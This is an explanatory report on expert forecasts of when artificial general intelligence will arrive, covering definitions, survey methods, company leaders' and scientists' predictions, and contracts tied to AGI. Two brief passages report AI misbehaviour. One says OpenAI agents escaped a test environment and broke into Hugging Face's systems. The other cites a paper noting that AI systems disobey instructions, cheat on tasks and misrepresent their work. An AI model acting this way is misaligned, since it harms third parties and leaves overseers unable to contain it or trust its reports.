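# Expert views on when artificial general intelligence will arrive and which ethical concerns come first

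## What is being forecast, and who counts as an expert

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or predicts protein structures. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technologies, and the computer scientists Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ben Goertzel popularized it in the early 2000s. Several of the largest AI companies now say they aim to build AGI. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual fields. A "timeline" is a person's or group's forecast of when AGI will arrive.

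Some published estimates say AGI has already arrived, while others put it in the next century. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two prominent AI researchers, argued in 2023 that the best chatbots of that year were already AGIs. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues accepted that claim only in part in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). No major lab claimed to have developed AGI in 2025, according to the resolution of *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, a question on Metaculus, a website that pools the public's forecasts. In early 2025, company leaders spoke of AGI arriving in two to five years, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. The same review gives 2033 as the central date of the Metaculus forecasts as of February 2026. Researchers surveyed in 2023 for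 *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gave 2047 under one wording of the question and 2116 under another. Experts polled in spring 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100.

These answers are as much as a hundred years apart, and much of that gap exists because people were answering different questions.

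### The definitions side by side

Seven definitions matter most for interpreting the forecast dates. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote one into its charter. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed a series of levels, of which "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people mean by AGI. Grace and colleagues used two: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts, has its own. Metaculus (2023) asks about a "weakly general" AI system, and a harder Metaculus question asks about a "general AI system". Manifold, a rival prediction market, copies the text of the harder question in *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

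| Definition | What a system must do | Physical work | Cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in the OpenAI charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Unclear | No limit | Unclear |
| Competent AGI | Reach at least the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Not required | No limit | Not required |
| HLMI | Do every task better than human workers, without help | Included | Cheaper than workers | Not required |
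| FAOL | Be able to do any occupation better than human workers | Included | Cheaper than workers | Not required |
| AGI for the Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Not required | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labor | On sale, though not necessarily in wide use |
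| Weakly general AI system | Pass a list of tests that a typical college-educated person would find easy | Not required | No limit | Not required |
| General AI system | Pass four harder tests, among them a two-hour adversarial Turing test | Robotic manipulation | No limit | Not required |

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves much open to interpretation. Morris and colleagues object that artistic or emotional skill may have no clear price. They add that a test of economic value seems to require deployment, which legal or ethical concerns could delay long after a system can do the work. They also doubt that OpenAI meant to include robots, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. Later documents do not resolve these questions. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, used both "AGI"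 and "superintelligence" without defining either. When 80,000 Hours tabulated company leaders' expectations, it listed their definition as "unclear".

The DeepMind scheme replaces the single threshold with two scales, generality and performance. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. Performance runs from Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human) through Competent, Expert (90th percentile) and Exceptional (99th percentile) to Superhuman (better than every human). The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate writers. Autonomy has a separate scale, because people may choose to give a very capable system little autonomy.

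For comparing forecasts, the ladder is useful mainly because Morris and colleagues placed other people's definitions on it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim corresponds to Emerging AGI, the lowest rung, while the definition in OpenAI's charter fits Exceptional AGI, three rungs higher. Two people using these two definitions could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree on whether AGI had arrived. However, the ladder doesn't include a method for grading real systems. Morris and colleagues declined to propose a benchmark or set the share of tasks a system must pass, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes the scheme for lacking an agreed procedure for revising its levels or tests.

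Definitions of superintelligence vary just as much. Morris and colleagues apply the term to a general system that outperforms every individual human. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires much more, that the system outperform large organizations, although both papers come from Google DeepMind and share Legg and Allan Dafoe as co-authors. In its example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and a superintelligence must do reliably better in perhaps a tenth of the time.

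Grace and colleagues wrote the most demanding definitions of human-level performance in the table. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to leave aside tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and added: "Think feasibility, not adoption." The FAOL question has the same instructions but asks about occupations. The two dates are about seventy years apart, although they should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The wording alone may explain the difference, which would make it purely a framing effect. But the FAOL respondents also had to think through particular jobs first (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher), and some may have pictured physical work, or actual adoption, only when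 asked about jobs.

That last confusion is easy to fall into. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment, which respondents had been told to ignore. The paper reviews the whole field for the policy research organization RAND and includes a chapter on the harm caused by unclear definitions. The review was drafted largely by language models under human direction.

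People often quote the Forecasting Research Institute's definition loosely. It fixes the human standard at 2025 performance. By contrast, a standard tied to whatever humans can do at the time keeps moving, since people with better tools become more capable, as Genewein and colleagues observe. The institute's own footnote summarizes the definition differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version raises the human standard and drops the cost limit. The panelists forecast the year when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be later than the year it first exists.

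Metaculus needs criteria that somebody can check, so its definition of AGI is narrower than the everyday idea. Its weaker question, *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, requires one unified system to meet all the criteria. Either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers" is enough, and in a dispute the question's author and two AI experts vote. 80,000 Hours criticizes the stronger question as both too strict and too lenient. The robotics condition could delay a positive resolution until long after AI can do most office work. But the criteria don't test for long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could meet them and still be unable to hold down most remote jobs.

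### What a 50% year is

Careful forecasters spread probability over many years rather than picking one. The "50% year" is the year by which a forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The remaining 50% covers both later arrival and no arrival at all.

For a group, somebody has to choose a way of combining the answers. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them, and averaged the curves. If F<sub>i</sub>(t) is respondent i's probability that HLMI will be feasible by year t, and there are n respondents, their 50% year is the t that solves

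(1/n) Σ F<sub>i</sub>(t) = 0.5.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead reports the median expert's answer. The two methods can give different dates. A minority of experts who give AGI almost no chance this century will lower an averaged probability curve, so it reaches 50% in a later year. A median counts them only as experts whose answers are later than the middle one, however extreme those answers are.

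Saying that AGI is possible by a given year is a different claim from saying that it is expected by then, though both can come from the same forecast. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so one person can accurately cite it for the view that AGI is possible by 2027 and another for the view that researchers expect it by 2047. Statements of possibility often come with no probability at all, as when Genewein and colleagues write that AGI may come into reach "perhaps within the next decade or less". 80,000 Hours compares its groups by the year in which each reaches a 25% chance, which makes all their forecasts look earlier than the 50% year would. For the Metaculus crowd in February 2026, the 25% year was 2029 and the 50% year was 2033.

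The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI, as the institute defines it, would arrive before 2100. The panel's median year of 2050 assumes that it does. Multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate, but 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than to 50%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability would have to be 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, which the panel reaches sometime between 2050 and 2065.

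Forecasts also differ in which event they predict. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when ordinary products use it, and when it measurably affects the economy or security. Computer scientists tend to forecast the capability and economists the effects, so a prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In American factories, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity, but software spreads much faster than wiring, so that interval may be a poor guide.

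Shared definitions would not make all experts agree. Sarma and colleagues find substantial disagreement even among people with similar training who look at the same data. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked every expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel identically worded questions. Differences between the experts still made up about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half.

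### Four groups called experts

Leaders of AI companies see the next generation of systems before anyone else, and 80,000 Hours says they have been among the most accurate about recent progress. But they also have the most to gain from being believed, because a short timeline helps to raise money. Someone who doubts that AGI is near is also unlikely to found a company to build it. 80,000 Hours judges that these leaders have been too optimistic in the past.

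Published researchers form a much wider group. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in any of six leading AI venues in the previous year, many of whom have no stake in AGI. These researchers know how the technology works, often in one narrow area, but judging trends across a whole field is a different skill. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the answers as one part of the evidence. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts suggests that some respondents may not hold their answers firmly.

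AI safety specialists study how advanced systems could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. They have usually spent more time than other researchers on the arguments about timelines, but people who think AGI is remote have little reason to enter the field, so a poll of its members partly reflects who chose to join. There is little direct evidence on them as a separate group. The closest study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 people, a mix of domain experts and generalist forecasters, who disagreed about the danger AI poses over the next century. It examined risk rather than timelines, and 22 people chosen because they disagreed are not a representative sample of AI safety specialists.

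Trained forecasters, unlike the other groups, have a measured track record. "Superforecasters" earned the title by being accurate on many questions, mostly political and economic ones that resolved within a few years. It is unknown whether that skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away, and most superforecasters know less about AI than the researchers do. Forecasters who follow AI closely, such as the Samotsvety team, know more about it, but they are selected for their interest in it. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus users are too.

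The groups overlap. Eli Lifland, a leader of Samotsvety, also worked on AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute counts industry leaders, economists and policy researchers as experts alongside AI scientists, so its expert median is not directly comparable with results from a survey of published authors.

### The results of 2026

All these groups have had new evidence to consider this year. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled human would need. In May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of 16 hours or more with a 50% success rate, but it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours.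 At 80% success the figure was 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to what the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents had predicted for the end of the year. Genewein and colleagues cite AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, though they add that such work is still very expensive.

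## When the leaders of AI companies expect AGI

Most leaders of AI companies who give a date expect AGI, or something close to it, before 2030, but they are seldom predicting the same event. The table gives one dated statement from each of ten leaders.

| Person | Date of statement | Claim | Definition offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | A system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind |
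| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | "Powerful AI" possibly one to two years away | Matches Nobel Prize winners across disciplines |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2026 | Superintelligence possible within about two years | None |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | OpenAI has, in his personal view, reached AGI | None; he left users to judge |
| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | By the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | AI smarter than any one human |
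| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | February 2026 | Within 12 to 18 months | AI does most white-collar computer tasks |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | March 2024 | Within five years | AI passes every human test |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2025 | Superintelligence in sight, with no date | None |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | October 2025 | By March 2028 (a company goal) | An automated AI researcher |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 | AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement |

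Suleyman's forecast to the *Financial Times* covers people who work at a computer, such as lawyers and accountants. It could come true even if AI remained poor at original research. Huang, whose company sells the chips that most AI developers use, said at Stanford that the answer depended on the definition of AGI. He expected AI to pass every test that people take within five years, but thought other definitions might take much longer to meet because scientists still disagree about how human minds work. Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter that superintelligence was in sight, but gave no date or way to recognize it.

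Pachocki and Clark were talking about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Its date matters beyond AI research because many forecasters expect other abilities to follow quickly. *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028* describes two internal goals that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented in a livestream: a system at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and one that conducts research itself by 2028. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that by its own measurements it had met the first goal, with people still setting the research priorities. A company goal is weaker evidence than a forecast, since managers often set targets they don't expect to hit. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did give probabilities, which the technology site The Decoder reported and which reach 50% in 2028.

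### How three forecasts have moved

Hassabis has given dates more often than most. In May 2023 he told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that AGI could be a few years away, maybe within a decade. In autumn 2024 he said it could come in as little as ten years, and by January 2025 he thought it was probably three to five years away. In December 2025 he lengthened his estimate, telling Axios that AGI could still be five to ten years off, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

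Hassabis shortened his forecast again during 2026. In April he called AGI very likely within five years and said computing power was the largest bottleneck, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻). In May he said 2029 or 2030, NDTV reported. In June he told an audience at Stanford's business school that it would take three to five years, give or take a year. In October, in a profile by the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine, he said two to three years and added, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

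Some of the sharp shortening that the press saw in Hassabis's October figure is due to the passage of time. His January 2025 forecast of three to five years meant early 2028 to early 2030, and his October 2026 forecast of two to three years meant late 2028 to late 2029. The two ranges nearly coincide, so over 21 months he moved his date later and then brought it back to about where it had been. The change since his Stanford talk is real but modest, with the middle of his range now a little over a year earlier. Even this sequence is uncertain. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that other outlets cite longer estimates from early 2026, at Davos and at a summit in India, and calls the exact trajectory disputed.

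Hassabis's definition of AGI is demanding and has stayed fairly stable. He wants a system to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein test" for it. In The Free Press Journal's version, developers would train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) instead describes a test that uses knowledge up to 1901 and Einstein's discoveries of 1905. In an April interview, Hassabis said that current systems don't keep learning from new experience, lose track of information over long tasks, and still make basic reasoning errors.

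Amodei's dates have moved less, but the AI he describes has become more capable. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour, a test that today's chatbots arguably pass. At Davos in January 2025, he was talking about AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", again within two to three years. According to the blogger jdinkla's compilation of forecasts, Anthropic's official position in March 2025 was that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has now begun.

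Amodei moved to later dates during 2025, according to a tracker in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* by the forecasting company FutureSearch. In his January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but might also take considerably longer. By March he was predicting "radical acceleration in 2026" to an audience at the bank Morgan Stanley.

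Altman's forecasts are harder to compare because he keeps changing the term. In May 2023 he and two colleagues thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, a claim about method that includes no date. In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, he spoke of superintelligence within about two years. NDTV's account equates this with AGI, although most definitions set a much higher bar for superintelligence. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that he went further on 27 July. The "singularity" is a hypothetical turning point at which AI surpasses human intelligence.

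Five weeks later, OpenAI's leaders disagreed about whether the term AGI was worth using. Altman called it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*, a summary of a press report. Within days Brockman, the company's president, closed a briefing on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Axios does not report him arguing that Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's own charter, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

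Altman's latest statements avoid the term AGI. On 1 December 2026, at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business, he predicted that progress would accelerate again in 2027 and that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing known in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Nobody could check that prediction, because it doesn't specify a task the models must perform.

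### Predictions that have fallen due

Some earlier claims were specific enough to check. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions about AI, had settled five by 4 September 2026. Four were wrong, including three from Musk, Amodei and Altman. The one correct forecast, by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, was that AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

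A score of one in five is weak evidence about company leaders in general, because the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. The site also sets its own criteria for success and uses two language models to check its verdicts. One of them is Grok, which Musk's own company makes. The wording of each of the three misses therefore needs checking.

Musk said in 2024 that AGI, if it means AI "smarter than the smartest human", was "probably next year, within two years", which points to 2025 or 2026. The forecast for 2025 failed by any ordinary reading. No major lab claimed to have AGI that year, according to the Metaculus question on the subject, and in December Hassabis still thought it was at least five years away. At Davos in January 2026, Musk again forecast AI smarter than any human within one to two years, by the end of 2026 or in 2027 at the latest.

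Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first deadline passed in September 2025 and the second in March 2026. Altman's remarks at the Amazon conference are evidence against both predictions. He said that at the start of 2026 people were using models for some coding, but that building entire applications with them was not yet mainstream. This is one executive's recollection, and he runs a competitor, but he has no obvious reason to understate how much code AI writes. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Programmers at an AI laboratory use these tools far more than programmers at a bank do, so his forecast could be close to right for AI laboratories and badly wrong for banks. For the software industry as a whole, the Ledger's verdict of "missed"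 seems right.

Altman's prediction is harder to judge. He wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". An agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. The Ledger drops the "may" and lists the claim as "AI agents join the workforce in 2025". Altman said only that this was possible, which is very hard to refute. The stronger claim, that agents would materially change what companies produce, looks premature. As late as September 2026, Axios described Astra as pushing agents closer to doing complex professional work on their own, but said it remained to be seen how well the model would do such work without critical errors.

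Two of these three predictions concerned the use of AI, to write code and as agents in companies. That use depends on how fast firms change the way they work, and someone who has seen the next model knows little more about that than anyone else.

The Ledger lists Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years as pending and rates Huang's prediction that AI will pass every human test by 2029 as on track.

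### Contracts that put a price on AGI

For years, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave both companies a financial stake in whether AGI had arrived. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces this arrangement back to the companies' 2019 partnership, under which OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI would gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

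The charter's definition was too vague for a contract with so much money at stake. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test the year before. They would count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because this test measures commercial success, a system could pass it by doing a few lucrative tasks very well. Competition could also keep prices so low that a system as capable as any person would fail.

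In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and its access to confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI said its revenue-share agreement with Microsoft would remain until the panel verified AGI.

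The present terms date from 27 April 2026 and remove that condition. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI published the same list of terms. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. Quartz (2026) also reads the terms to mean that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI before determining its obligations.

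Microsoft took in $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the three months to 30 September 2026, almost 11% of its revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). That figure includes both the revenue share and OpenAI's payments for cloud computing, which Microsoft did not report separately. Press reports put the share at 20% of OpenAI's revenue, but neither company has confirmed this. Brockman's statement in September that OpenAI had reached AGI did not affect these payments. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI six months earlier, in March, and the panel had agreed, the revenue share would have ended.

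A second contract may still tie money to AGI. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at once and $35 billion when certain conditions were met, which OpenAI did not specify. Shortly before the announcement, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the conditions under negotiation were a stock market listing or an AGI milestone. Filings that GeekWire examined confirm that a listing would oblige Amazon to invest the remaining $35 billion. A "Mandatory Funding Event" would too, but the companies blacked out the definition of that event. The obligation expires at the end of 2028.

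Altman told the television channel CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." That doesn't rule out AGI as the hidden milestone, although GeekWire takes it as a sign that the milestone is something else. Microsoft's old rights stopped at AGI, whereas the reported condition would make Amazon start paying at AGI. If the report is correct, OpenAI would need to reach the milestone before 2029 to receive $35 billion. Outsiders can't tell whether the milestone is AGI until the companies publish the definition.

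### Whether the money explains the dates

Critics say the leaders of AI companies name early dates to attract investors, and defenders usually reply that these leaders have seen systems the public has not. One test of the criticism is when the leaders changed their predictions. AI companies have needed more money every year, so if fundraising drove the predictions, the timelines should get shorter and hardly ever longer.

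In 2025, Amodei and Hassabis both moved to later dates, and so did people with no AI company to finance, including the Metaculus forecasters and AI 2027's lead writers. Between January and April 2026, everyone in FutureSearch's tracker who published an update moved to an earlier date. FutureSearch admits that its common definition, the automation of most purely cognitive labor, fits some of the people it includes only loosely, and it rounds all forecasts to four points in time. Still, leaders and outsiders changed direction together, which suggests that they were responding to the same evidence. This doesn't show whether the leaders' dates are too early overall, because someone whose forecasts were always three years too early could still revise them in the same direction as everyone else.

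The incentive also differs between leaders. In February 2026 OpenAI was raising $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, and that month Altman told the summit in India that superintelligence might be two years away. Google can pay for DeepMind's research from its own profits, so Hassabis has less need to impress investors, yet his date is about as early as anyone's. He still has financial interests, because he also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 reports that the company's progress is one reason for his shorter forecast. Under a change announced in August, he became Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chairman, and he no longer manages the laboratory day to day.

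According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis said he intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. This motive is more respectable than fundraising, but it could bias a forecast in the same direction, because a leader who thinks society is unprepared has a reason to stress the early end of the range.

Company leaders do have information that others lack. In early September 2026, just before Astra's release, Altman told Axios (2026) that OpenAI would soon have far more capable models, and asked people to trust him. At a preview for customers, he said he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters". When OpenAI released Astra, it reported that the model had helped improve a mathematical result about the gaps between prime numbers. This gives his claim some support, although helping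 to improve a result is less than inventing something.

Inside knowledge of this kind probably gives leaders an advantage for about one generation of models. It should make them good at predicting the next year, but no better than other specialists at predicting 2030. Yet the three failed predictions all covered periods of three months to two years, when inside knowledge should have helped most. Two of them depended on adoption, which partly excuses the errors. Even so, the record gives little reason to prefer a leader's date for AGI to an informed outsider's, and some reason to expect AGI later than the leader predicts.

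Since the summer of 2026 some of these leaders have also been asking for slower progress, which looks odd if their aim is to excite investors. Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September. Altman told Axios that the speed of OpenAI's work would now depend on "how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. By then OpenAI had slowed parts of its frontier research and delayed a major training run, as Altman explained in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. According to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, he also told Fortune he would be willing to tell investors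 that OpenAI had to make a decision "extremely against your financial interest".

Companies' actions are better evidence here than their words. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". A company that cared only about its next funding round would not choose to do that, so the pause is evidence against the crudest form of the charge. The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because OpenAI acted after its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. After that, continuing might have harmed OpenAI more than pausing.

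Asking for a slowdown is also compatible with promoting the product, since a company that warns that its next models will be dangerously powerful is telling investors that they will be powerful. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Altman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and that he and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build it than surrender human control. Such a limit would seem urgent only to someone who thinks superintelligence is fairly close. The proposal would also apply to every leading developer, and OpenAI complained in the same document that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Common rules would make its caution less of a competitive disadvantage.

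The calls to slow down therefore make it more likely that these leaders believe their own forecasts, but they don't make the forecasts more accurate. They also add uncertainty, because an effective slowdown would delay AGI. The leaders' recent forecasts show little sign of allowing for a slowdown. Hassabis gave his shortest estimate of the year a month after Amodei's essay, and Altman predicted faster progress through 2027 the day after he called for limits.

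## When scientists outside company leadership expect AGI, and why they disagree

Some prominent AI scientists who don't lead one of the large AI companies expect AGI within a few years, others expect it in the 2030s or 2040s, and a few decline to name a date. Many of them have ties to the industry. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and then founded his own company, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, co-founded the startup World Labs.

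The eight positions below date from different years. Only Hinton's reflects the models released in 2026. The others show how each scientist reasoned, but those scientists may give different dates today.

| Scientist | Date of statement | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | November 2026 | Possibly within 10 years | AI smarter than people |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | Roughly 5 to 20 years | AI that surpasses people |
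| Yann LeCun | October 2024 | Several years to a decade, perhaps much longer | Human-level AI |
| Gary Marcus | December 2024 | Not by the end of 2027 (a bet) | AI that can do eight of ten hard tasks |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade | AGI |
| François Chollet | 2025 | About five years | AGI |
| Richard Sutton | 2015 | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | Human-level AI |
| Fei-Fei Li | October 2024 | None | She said she didn't know what AGI means |

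Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. In 2023 he changed that to five to twenty years, without much confidence. His estimate has hardly changed since. In November 2026 he said it "might happen within 10 years", which means by 2036, near the middle of his 2023 range. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports that he had been frightened by lectures from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September and who talks about the next 18 months.

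Bengio also changed his mind in 2023. He had thought in terms of decades or centuries until he saw what ChatGPT and its successors could do. Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, said in 2025 that he had cut his estimate from about ten years to about five, because newer models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar problems. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, changed his opinion of today's tools but did not give a new date. In October 2025 he called AI agents "slop", and two months later he was calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession", according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

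### From longer tasks to a feedback loop

Scientists who expect AGI early point out that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks and do a growing share of AI research. If these trends continue, they argue, each generation of systems will help build the next one faster, and progress will accelerate.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out this argument and its evidence. It defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration caused by AI that compresses years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. They also include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so the paper partly represents the industry's view. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did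 not take part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

The paper, published on 28 September 2026, doesn't forecast AGI, but it states that "some tentative extrapolations of recent trends" suggest AI will automate AI research projects lasting months by mid-2028. According to a note, the length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster rate continues, AI systems will be able to do work that takes a human expert several months by mid-2028.

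That result depends heavily on the assumed doubling rate and success rate. METR's estimate from May 2026 was at least 16 hours at 50% success, and mid-2028 is about 26 months later. Doubling every three months would turn 16 hours into more than three years of full-time work, well beyond what Chan and colleagues claim. Doubling every seven months would give about five weeks. At 80% success, METR's figure was just over three hours, and the same two rates would give about seven months and about one week. The claim about mid-2028 therefore has some margin if the recent pace holds, but it fails if progress returns to the earlier rate.

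Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. They also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and that systems with high benchmark scores don't always make people more productive. They expect much more automation of AI research over the next few years, but say only that full automation in that time "should be taken seriously".

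Most of the evidence on AI's share of research comes from the companies. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. Google says it uses AI to some degree in almost all its coding, technical design and generation of research ideas. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by the governance research institute GovAI, adds that OpenAI's systems now routinely do research tasks that would take its staff days.

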